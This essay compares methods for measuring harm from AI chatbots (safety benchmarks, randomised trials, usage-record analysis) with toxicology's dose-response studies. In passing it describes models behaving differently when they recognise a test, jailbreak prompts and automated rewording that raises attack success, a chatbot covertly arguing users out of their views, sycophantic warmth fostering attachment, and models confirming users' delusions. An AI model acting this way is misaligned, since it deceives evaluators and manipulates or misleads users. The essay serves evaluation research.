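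That calculation works only if the test prompts resemble the hazardous prompts that real users send, and AILuminate's designers have little evidence on this. They compared the lengths of their prompts with those of messages from a public chatbot site, but they list among possible faults that they had not compared the prompts with those from a system in use. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

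The rat experiment had several dose levels, but a benchmark usually has only one. MLCommons' jailbreak test in effect adds a second, since it compares answers to plain prompts with answers to prompts designed to defeat safeguards. Of 39 systems, 35 got a lower grade on the prompts designed to defeat safeguards. Researchers could add more levels and plot failure rate against attack strength.

Such a curve would still describe only how the model responds to prompts. The answers go to a grader and nobody acts on them, so the curve would not show how people respond to the model. A failure is therefore closer to a leak from a container than to a tumour in a rat. Knowing how easily the container leaks is useful, but it doesn't show how much of the contents makes someone ill.

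Benchmarks also lack a control group, so they give no estimate of $p(0)$, the risk without exposure. A user who gets harmful instructions from a model might have found the same instructions with a search engine. As a rule of thumb, AILuminate's standard allows answers to contain general information that is common knowledge, much as a search engine would provide, unless the user shows malicious intent. This rule is reasonable for graders, but it replaces a measurement with a judgement about what people could have found elsewhere.

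For these reasons, a benchmark is weaker evidence about harm than a dose-response study. Its closest counterpart in toxicology is probably the quick laboratory test for genetic mutation, which can show that a chemical deserves attention but not how many people will get cancer from it.

Even if a model passes all 1,000 prompts in a category, its true failure rate on prompts of that kind could be as high as 0.3%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that receives 100,000 such prompts a day would have 300 failures a day. A no-effect level from a small group of rats has the same limitation, because the group may be too small to reveal a rare effect.

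### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks are popular because they are inexpensive and quick to repeat. Once the prompts and graders exist, running the test again requires no volunteers, patients or years of follow-up. A developer can repeat a benchmark after every update and find out within days whether the update made the model worse. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that 109 models have been tested so far.

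Fixed prompts allow fair comparisons between models, because differences between their users do not affect the scores. Developers can use the results for each hazard to see which safeguards need work.

Outsiders can run benchmarks without access to a company's records, which is a major advantage when the company has a stake in the result. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AIR-Bench 2024* provides results for 66 models on 7,723 test items and includes the individual responses, so anyone can check the grading. But the results site marks this benchmark as saturated, which generally means that the best models all score too well for it to distinguish between them.

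A drawback of publishing prompts is that developers can train a model on them. MLCommons avoids this by hiding its official prompts and graders, but outsiders then have to trust grading they can't inspect. MLCommons also isn't entirely independent of the industry. Engineers from Google, Microsoft and Nvidia helped to develop AILuminate, and companies that sponsored it could choose to have their systems in the first set of results. This doesn't show that the grades are biased, but ACGIH's history is a good reason to want outside checks.

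The strongest argument for benchmarks is that developers can run them before releasing a model. Usage data can reveal a dangerous failure only after it has happened with real users. If a model readily gives instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands, its developer has enough reason to hold it back without knowing how many users would ask for them.

### What the proposed reforms would repair

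Yu and colleagues recommend weighting failures by severity, adjusting failure rates for how often each kind of prompt occurs in real use, and tying tests more closely to deployment. In their simplest example, they multiply the share of AIR-Bench prompts that Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, did not refuse by the share of real messages in the same category. The shares of real messages come from WildChat, a collection of about a million exchanges between users and chatbots.

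| Category | Test prompts refused | Share of real messages | Estimated failures per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The refusal rates are fairly similar, but the estimated number of failures is about a thousand times higher for sexual content than for self-harm. The estimates correct a flaw in the raw scores, which don't account for how common each category is. They are still rough, because WildChat's users are not typical of all chatbot users, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, and many real messages with sexual content may be nothing like the test prompts.

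Severity weights would fix a different problem. If an average failure on self-harm did more than a thousand times as much damage as one on sexual content, self-harm would become the larger problem again. But a weight chosen by experts is an opinion about how bad a failure is, and multiplying it by a failure rate doesn't make it a measurement. Using one fixed weight per failure also assumes that the tenth harmful answer a person reads does as much damage as the first. This is the straight-line model from toxicology, without the data toxicologists would use to test it. Yu and colleagues warn that twice as many failures on extremism could do far more than twice the harm.

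In another example, they estimate what copyright failures might cost a chatbot service with 1,000 daily users. They multiply a benchmark failure rate of 0.6% by the frequency of relevant prompts, the chance of legal action, the number of queries and the average damages, and get roughly $10,000 a year. Only the failure rate comes from the benchmark. For the chance of legal action, they divide the number of US copyright lawsuits by the number of takedown notices, most of which presumably have nothing to do with chatbots. They have no figure for how many jailbreak attempts concern copyright, so they use the frequency of all jailbreak attempts. They present the result as an illustration, and it is useful mainly for showing how many numbers besides the benchmark result such an estimate requires.

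They also suggest adding safety margins, as engineers do, and treating the benchmark failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in deployment. The margins seem sensible, but the lower bound is wrong for ordinary use, because a model that fails on 5% of prompts chosen to provoke failure will usually fail on far fewer than 5% of all messages. The bound makes more sense for a determined attacker, who can keep rewording a prompt until it works. In a preliminary study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, automated rewording raised the success rate of prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

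The most complete example, by Yu and colleagues, combines several of the reforms. They wrote mental-health scenarios involving American teenagers, some spread over several turns of conversation. They weighted the scenarios by severity and used surveys to estimate how many teenagers would have such conversations with each chatbot. An AI grader assessed the answers and agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of a sample of 30.

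In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard for a good answer 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times larger for the OpenAI model, because the surveys suggested that ChatGPT reached 59% of teenagers and Claude 3%. Per conversation, the OpenAI model's estimated burden was about a third lower. The total would help a regulator decide where to look first, but a parent choosing a chatbot would want the figure per conversation.

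Both figures depend on assumptions about how often teenagers have these conversations. Company records could replace those assumptions with counts, but they would not show whether an inadequate answer made a teenager's crisis worse. Yu and colleagues say their figure estimates neither the probability of harm nor the number of people harmed. To estimate those, researchers would have to compare what happens to similar people who receive different answers.

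## Randomised trials in which people use AI

A randomised trial can make that comparison. Researchers randomly assign people to different versions of an AI system, or to no AI, so that the groups are alike on average in everything else. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the difference in AI is the likely cause. When one group uses no AI, the trial estimates $p(d) - p(0)$, the missing part of the risk formula.

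### Varying how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the closest chatbot equivalent of the formaldehyde experiment. The researchers varied one behaviour, relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, professes feelings, claims to have had experiences, and takes an interest in the user as a friend might.

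They used Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Kirk and colleagues had AI models write about 16,000 pairs of replies, one warm and one distant. They then trained a single list of numbers, a steering vector. Adding it to the activations at one layer makes the warm reply more likely, and subtracting it makes the distant reply more likely:

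$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the activations at that layer, $v$ is the steering vector, and $\lambda$ is the dose. At $\lambda = 0$ the model behaves as usual. At +1 it is very warm, and at −1 it is cold and formal.

Kirk and colleagues steered the models instead of using the easier method of instructing them to be warm, because users can talk a chatbot out of an instruction. When simulated users asked for a different manner partway through a conversation, the behaviour of instructed models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while that of strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. As a check, 297 people also rated how relationship-seeking the chatbot was, and their ratings rose linearly with $\lambda$.

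Steering the model towards warmth also raised its score on a test of sycophancy, from 37% at $\lambda = -1.5$ to 89% at $\lambda = +1.5$. Some of the effects described below could therefore be due to sycophancy rather than warmth.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up and 1,996 had at least one conversation. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned about 400 people to each of five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also separately randomised whether participants discussed emotional matters or British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people used the same chatbots in a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

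The table compares people at the two positive doses with people at the two negative ones. All the outcomes are participants' own ratings, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference, warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
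| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Most of these effects were largest at 0.5 and smaller at 1. People apparently prefer a friendly chatbot to a gushing one. A trial that tested only the two extremes would therefore have underestimated the effect on attachment. The rat experiment, by contrast, included a very high dose because toxicologists generally expect a higher dose to do at least as much harm.

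The warm chatbots' advantage in appeal also shrank. People rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of each week rose by about 2 points a week across all groups, and slightly faster with the warmer chatbots. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to the distinction in addiction research between liking something and wanting it. The comparison is suggestive, but most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so sadness may not have been building steadily.

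To measure attachment without relying on ratings, Kirk and colleagues told participants at the end that the servers would shut down, and let them either finish at once or stay to say goodbye. Although staying took extra time for no extra pay, 44% stayed, and the odds of staying were twice as high after a month of conversations as after one session. This supports the idea that attachment grows with repetition, although the researchers did not randomise participants between the two trials. The evidence for an effect of warmth is weaker, because many participants also said goodbye to the coldest chatbot and the overall difference between warm and cold was not significant.

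Kirk and colleagues also counted people who came to like the chatbot less over the month but felt sadder each week when the conversations ended. About 23% of participants fitted this pattern. The researchers estimate one additional case for every 23 people who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, a difference of about 4 percentage points. They estimate one additional case for every 11 people who used a warm chatbot and discussed emotional matters, compared with people who did neither, a difference of about 9 points.

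The risk formula uses figures of this kind, but these have two limitations. First, the comparison group used a cold chatbot, so the figures are not differences from $p(0)$. Second, a person fits the pattern if liking falls slightly and sadness rises slightly, which is far from a diagnosis of dependence.

The warm chatbots had no discernible effect on established scales of depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so a sizeable average benefit or harm over four weeks is unlikely. At the end of the month, emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations worse among people who discussed their emotions than among people who discussed policy. The single-session trial suggests this was because the policy group improved, not because talking about emotions made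 anyone worse.

### Where existing chatbots fall on the scale

Kirk and colleagues also estimated the dose that existing chatbots deliver. They put 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score every reply for relationship-seeking. They scored the steered Llama model in the same way to convert the other models' scores into values of $\lambda$. The median model released in 2025 had an estimated $\lambda$ of 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.39.

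Having an exposure estimate and a dose-response curve in the same unit is rare in AI research. It also avoids the worst problem in the formaldehyde dispute, where people breathe far less than the lowest dose given to the rats. The typical chatbot falls between two doses that Kirk and colleagues tested, 0 and 0.5, so its effect can be estimated by interpolation, without any assumption about a threshold. According to their curves, it is already warm enough to produce more attachment than an unsteered Llama.

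A hygienist would still object that 0.28 is closer to a fixed monitor's reading than to a personal sample. It describes how models reply to the researchers' prompts, taken from a set written to test for relationship-seeking. The median also gives an obscure model the same weight as one with hundreds of millions of users. A personal sample would score the replies that particular people receive and record how long they spend reading them.

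The measurement may also be out of date. Scores were rising by 0.95 points a year on the ten-point scale, and one unit of $\lambda$ corresponds to roughly 2.4 points, so the typical dose was rising by about 0.4 a year. If that continued, the median model of 2026 would be near 0.7, past the peak of the curve, and a further increase in warmth might reduce attachment. Developers may equally have made their models less warm since then, and finding out would require repeating the measurement.

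### Minutes of use

Time spent with a chatbot is a more familiar measure than $\lambda$ and much easier for a company to record. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI recorded it for 981 people who used ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4o model, for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three tasks (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice), and asked everyone to talk to the chatbot for at least five minutes a day.

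People used the chatbot for 5.3 minutes a day on average, but individual averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. Those who used it longer were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the month, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their scores on these measures at the start.

The participants chose how many minutes they spent with the chatbot, so this apparent dose-response relationship might not mean that the chatbot caused loneliness. Someone whose marriage broke down in the second week might become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more, even if the chatbot had no effect on loneliness. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the month would not help, because the marriage was still intact then. The problem is less severe in a factory, where a worker's job, rather than their mood, mostly determines how much benzene they breathe.

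Participants were randomly assigned to modes and tasks, but part of the analysis weakens the benefit of randomisation. Fang and colleagues compared the modes while holding daily time constant, even though the mode itself affected how long people talked. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice, so someone who spent six minutes a day was unusually keen for the text group but ordinary for the voice group. At equal minutes, voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users, but this could be partly because the comparison matches different kinds of people.

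Loneliness also fell a little on average over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues had no group that went without a chatbot, and they acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could explain the fall.

### Covert and open persuasion

Researchers have probably run more experiments on political persuasion than on any other harm from AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI models with champion debaters and professional political canvassers. According to Tadepalli's summary in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), the models moved people's views about 5 points further than the human experts did, across nearly 20,000 conversations. Tadepalli argues that persuasion on this scale has not appeared outside experiments.

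One possible reason is that experiments assign people to conversations meant only to persuade them, which few people seek out. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first group received a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second received an unmodified chatbot. The third received the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

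Eight weeks with the covert chatbot moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. In standard deviations, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36, a smaller ratio but still more than tenfold.

The 1 point is the total effect of every covert argument a person met in eight weeks. If small doses added up linearly, as ppm-years assume, the covert chatbot would need 168 weeks, over three years, to match one open conversation. The effect could build more slowly than that if people forget each argument before meeting the next, or faster if they gradually come to take a one-sided view for granted.

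The average also combines how many arguments people met with how much each one moved them, which the risk formula treats separately. The covert chatbot argued only when the policy came up, so someone who used it only for recipes and spreadsheets received no dose. If the effect was small because the policy seldom came up, a slanted chatbot could have a much larger effect on a subject that people raise every day, such as their health. If the effect was small because people met plenty of arguments and ignored them, there is less reason to worry.

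Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. This seems a fair criticism of using the 21 points as a forecast, since such a conversation is like the top dose in a rat study, far above what most people receive.

The 1-point effect could still decide a close election if a company or government pushed tens of millions of users towards the result it wanted. The covert chatbot instead argued against whatever each person already believed, so its effects on supporters and opponents would tend to cancel out. Bogen warned about this sort of harm, which builds up unnoticed at low doses. Here the effect has been measured, and over eight weeks it was small for each person.

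### What is the unit of dose?

In the trials so far, researchers have used or implied several units of dose, and they controlled only some of them.

| Trial | Possible unit of dose | What determined the dose |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Intensity of relationship-seeking ($\lambda$) | Random assignment |
| Kirk and colleagues | Number of conversations (one or about twenty) | Which of two separate trials a person joined |
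| Fang and colleagues | Minutes a day | The participant's choice |
| Velez and colleagues | Covert arguments met | How often the subject came up |

The results from Kirk and colleagues are evidence against measuring dose as intensity multiplied by time, as epidemiologists do with ppm-years. By that measure, twenty conversations at $\lambda = 1$ are twice the dose of twenty at 0.5 and should produce at least as much attachment, but they produced less. More conversations also made the warm chatbots less engaging while sadness at losing them grew, so a single cumulative dose could not predict both outcomes without a separate curve for each.

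For attachment, an assessor would want separate records of intensity and the number of conversations. For persuasion, the number of arguments and whether they were open or covert both seem to matter. Minutes of use remain popular because every company already has them, but they are a poor substitute for either set of measures, because an hour of help with a spreadsheet counts the same as an hour of intimate conversation.

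Even $\lambda$ does not transfer directly between models, because the steering vector is specific to one version of Llama. Other researchers could instead reuse the grader's ten-point score, but they would first need to check that graders agree with one another and with people.

### Medical advice: benchmark scores and users' decisions

For some kinds of harm, the main question is whether people achieve more with an AI system than without one. A model may score very well when tested alone and still give little help to the person using it.

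Andrew Bean of Oxford, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, also led a trial of medical advice. The University of Oxford describes it as the largest study so far of people using language models for medical decisions. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly breathless. Nearly 1,300 people in Britain tried to work out what might be wrong and what to do, such as see a doctor or go to hospital. Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice* reports that some of them used one of three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used internet search engines.

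According to CancerConnect's *Are AI Chatbots Safe for Medical Advice?*, AI models working alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%. The models alone recommended the right level of care in more than half of cases, while people using them chose it in fewer than 45%. People using the models did no better than the control group on either measure.

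Much of the models' medical knowledge evidently did not reach users. Users often did not know which details to mention. Small changes in wording produced very different answers, and the models mixed good suggestions with bad ones, and users could not tell which were which. A benchmark avoids the problem of missing details because its designers write all the relevant ones into the prompt.

Rebecca Payne, the lead doctor on the study, warned that asking a language model about symptoms can be dangerous. Some of the answers were bad, but internet searches also return bad answers. The trial gives good evidence that these chatbots did not help and much weaker evidence that they made people worse off. The participants were also reading about invented patients. People with real symptoms know more about how they feel, though they may be too frightened or too ill to describe it well.

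GPT-4o and the other two models date from 2024, and OpenAI's flagship is now GPT-6.2 Astra. Newer models do well on tests of this kind. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports results for six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, that judged how urgently patients needed care in 60 cases. Their answers fell within the accepted range 82% of the time, though this cannot be compared with the Oxford figure of just over half because the cases were different. When the researchers rewrote the cases in everyday language, accuracy dropped by 9 points for Claude Opus and 7.5 for GPT-5.3 Instant but hardly changed for three of the other models, so at least some newer models are less sensitive to wording.

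However, that test involved no users, and the Oxford models had also done well without them. A better model might close the gap if it asked for the details that people leave out. To test this idea, *SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to five versions of a symptom-checking chatbot, some of which were instructed to draw out more information. All five groups used AI, so this design can rank chatbots but cannot compare them with a search engine or with no help.

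### Laboratory biology: novices with and without AI

Developers worry that a language model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Models answer difficult questions about biology very well, but laboratory work also takes practical skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) therefore tested 153 people with little laboratory experience, giving them eight weeks to complete a series of tasks relevant to such misuse. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

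Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main series, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). These results are too imprecise to show whether the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The confidence interval runs from a three-quarters cut in the success rate to an increase of 2.6 times. People with AI got further through the tasks on average. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range that included no effect.

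On one task, they found no significant relationship between how much people used the models and how well people did. They take this as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship, but it is weak evidence because the estimate was imprecise and people chose how much to use the models. Those who were struggling may have asked for the most help, which would hide a benefit.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. The benefit was much clearer on these problems than in laboratory work. Text from an AI model can answer a question on a screen, but people in the laboratory had to carry out the answer by hand. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube videos more helpful than any single AI model.

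Most participants in the laboratory trial used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, those models were at least six months old, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released much stronger ones since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. Treating a 5.2% success rate from the summer of 2025 as reassurance about a model released in late 2026 would be reckless. The trial is better evidence that benchmark scores cannot replace measuring what people manage to do.

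### Doses that researchers cannot assign

The medical and laboratory trials tested particular products, so their results may no longer hold when better products arrive. Kirk and colleagues tested a behaviour, so their results may stay useful for longer. If a new chatbot scores the same on that behaviour as Llama did at $\lambda = 0.5$, their curve gives at least a first guess at how attached people will become, even though the underlying model is different. Trials of this kind would be more useful to regulators, who cannot commission a new one for every release.

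Background exposure is another difficulty. Kerns and colleagues controlled all the air their rats breathed during exposure, but participants in an AI trial can close the assigned chatbot and open another. A third of the participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. For some of them, ten minutes a day with an experimental chatbot may have added little to an already large dose.

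The trials of attachment lasted four weeks and the persuasion trial eight, too short to detect harms that take years to appear. The participants were volunteers, and Kirk and colleagues recruited only adults and screened out people who failed checks of attention and engagement before the trial began. The users who cause the most concern, teenagers and people in a mental health crisis, are also the hardest to recruit ethically.

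Even a trial of 2,000 people can miss a rare harm. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to report harm, and people pressed it only for technical faults. Zero reports of harm among 1,996 participants would be compatible with a true rate as high as 1 in 670. The button would also have missed any harm that people did not notice during a conversation.

The hardest limit to get around is how large a dose researchers can assign. Toxicologists gave rats a concentration of formaldehyde that caused cancer in almost half of them, but no ethics committee would let researchers assign a lonely person to six hours a day with the most seductive chatbot they could build. Researchers can, however, recruit people who already use chatbots that heavily and ask a random half to cut down. This would expose nobody to more than they had chosen, and it would measure the part of the dose-response curve where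 harm seems most likely. Researchers would first have to find those people. The heaviest user in the trial by Fang and colleagues averaged less than half an hour a day, and people who use chatbots for much longer are easier to find in a company's usage records.

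## Usage records: counting harmful exchanges in deployed systems

A company that runs a chatbot usually has a record of what its users typed and what the model replied. These records include the heavy users who are missing from trials. The conversations are also real, so the records avoid the problem of a model behaving differently when it detects a test. They help to estimate $N(d)$, the exposure part of the risk formula.

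The first difficulty is reading the records, because they contain private details about people's illnesses, affairs and business plans, and there are far too many conversations for human reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searched through ChatGPT messages and could not keep up. Developers therefore use AI models to read the conversations and give staff only summaries and totals.

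### How Clio works

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a system called Clio for this purpose. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe its main steps:

1. Extraction. A model reads each conversation and writes a short summary, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details. A long exchange about a quarrel with a named sister might become "the user wants help wording a message to a relative".
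2. Clustering. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups conversations with similar lists.
3. Size thresholds. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts, because a description of a very small group could identify someone.
4. Group summaries. A model reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining group and writes a title and description, again without private details.
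5. Audit. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

Clio then arranges the groups from broad to narrow so that analysts can browse them. In a test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, it recovered the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. In a check on 5,000 real conversations, no private information reached the final descriptions. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

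Anthropic's staff read some conversations. To find people who break its rules, the company runs Clio without the size thresholds or the audit, and it can trace the results to accounts. A few authorised employees may then read the conversations that look suspicious.

Clio can find problems that nobody thought to test for, which very few benchmarks are designed to do. It revealed a network of accounts all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they were part of a spam operation. However, the size thresholds remove rare events along with private details. If one person obtained instructions for a weapon, the conversation would probably be removed at the third step, and Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

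### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Clustering shows what kinds of conversation people have. To count a particular behaviour, a developer also needs a grader with a written definition of it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) added graders to Clio to study disempowerment. They define a conversation as disempowering if it makes people's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values.

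One study randomly sampled about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. A conversation had severe "reality distortion potential" if, for example, Claude confirmed a user's delusion that government agents were following them, and the user hardly questioned Claude's answer.

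| What the grader found | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

The two other kinds of severe potential, in which users hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the model, were rarer than reality distortion. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, Sharma and colleagues estimate about 76,000 daily cases of severe reality distortion potential. The estimate assumes that the chatbot and its users resemble Claude and its users, but Sharma and colleagues expect rates to vary a lot between companies.

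Rates also varied by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% in software development, which accounted for about 40% of use. The overall rate would therefore fall if more programmers used Claude, even if conversations about relationships stayed the same.

Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. Ratings were lower where users had acted against their own values, probably because expressions of regret were one of the signs used to identify these conversations. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, but the result is a good reason not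 to rely on complaints to find this kind of harm.

It also raises the worry that training models to please users will make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, which predicts the replies that people will like and helps to train chatbots. They used it to select from up to 32 replies to each of 360 difficult prompts. This selection hardly changed the share of disempowering replies, so the training signal neither encouraged nor discouraged them on these prompts.

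### Why "potential" is exposure

Sharma and colleagues explain "potential" with the example of a doctor. Patients depend on doctors for treatment and for much of what they know about their own health, so a consultation has the potential to disempower them even if the doctor behaves perfectly. A severe rating likewise shows that a user received a reply that could distort their beliefs. This is similar to finding solvent vapour in a worker's breathing zone, which establishes exposure but not illness.

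Signs that users adopted beliefs or regretted actions are closer to what a toxicologist would call a response. Some users said they had sent a message that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it. But the grader could detect this only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation, so Sharma and colleagues think their rates are probably a lower bound. They also had no unexposed group, so $p(0)$ is unknown here too. Some people who ended a relationship because of a conspiracy theory might have done so without Claude.

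Conversations showed disempowerment potential, and signs that disempowerment had actually occurred, more often when the user seemed more vulnerable or more attached to the chatbot. This pattern resembles a dose-response curve, but the same model rated both the user and the disempowerment from the same text, and a dramatic conversation could easily get high ratings on every scale. In addition, vulnerability measures how susceptible a person is, not the dose they receive.

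### ChatGPT users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for a much larger group of users:

| Possible signs | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two suicide figures use different definitions because the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplies the user shares by roughly 800 million weekly users, which gives about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. Some people are in more than one group.

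The first two rows describe people's condition, which ChatGPT may or may not have affected. Many of these people would have been in crisis anyway, and some may have turned to ChatGPT for help. Emotional attachment to ChatGPT, however, can develop only in people who use it.

To estimate exposure, we would need to know how many of these people received a bad reply. OpenAI reports that, in real use, an update to GPT-5 made replies that fell short of the company's standards 65% to 80% less frequent, depending on the subject. It does not give the rate before or after the update. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to 17.5% or from 2% to 0.7%, which would be very different amounts of exposure.

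OpenAI also tested the update on sets of deliberately difficult conversations. The share of unsatisfactory replies about psychosis, mania and similar problems fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, while the estimated reduction in real use was 65%. For emotional reliance, the reductions were 94% in the test and about 80% in use. For suicide and self-harm, they were 61% in the test and 65% in use. The tests correctly predicted improvement in all three areas but overestimated it in the first two.

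OpenAI says its shares of users and messages come from an initial analysis and may change materially as its definitions and methods develop. OpenAI's later *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gives no new shares.

### Measuring the model's replies

OpenAI's figures mostly describe users, while Sharma and colleagues' ratings depend on both the model's replies and the user's reaction. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), who work at Microsoft, propose measuring only the replies. They argue that a company cannot observe psychological harm directly, because it may build up over many conversations and depends on circumstances the company doesn't know. The model's replies are easy to observe, and the developer can change them.

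They define eight behaviours that could plausibly lead to harm. In four, the model claims to have consciousness, human experiences, a body or emotions. In the other four, it encourages attachment by presenting the conversation as meeting its own needs, offers itself as a substitute for human relationships, promises always to agree with the user, or helps violate someone's privacy. A single instance may be harmless, so they recommend adding up detections over time.

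Akpinar and colleagues built detectors using AI graders' labels for 47,062 model replies to artificial prompts. In the best detector, a classifier that needs little compute picks out suspicious replies, and a language model then judges them. On a separate set of replies labelled by a person, the detector's precision (the share of its flags that were correct) averaged 86% across the eight behaviours, and its recall (the share of true cases it found) averaged 76%. On real chatbot exchanges from WildChat, the classifier cut the language model's workload by 97.1%.

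The 86% precision would not hold in ordinary traffic, because the labelled replies contained a far higher share of true cases. If a fifth of the labelled replies were true cases, the precision and recall would imply that the detector wrongly flags about 3% of harmless replies. At that rate, if only 1 in 1,000 replies in ordinary traffic were a true case, about 2% of the detector's flags would be correct. Akpinar and colleagues do not claim to measure prevalence. In the real conversations, people checked only the flagged replies, so the researchers could not tell how many cases the detector missed.

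### Rare cases and imperfect graders

The same problem affects every count of rare behaviour. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true cases that a grader flags, and specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it does not flag. The table shows the results for a million conversations if 1 in 1,000 contains the behaviour and the grader has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

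| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With the behaviour | 1,000 | 900 |
| Without it | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

The grader flags 1.09% of conversations, about eleven times the true prevalence, and only about 8% of the flagged conversations are true cases. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a footnote, explaining that if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

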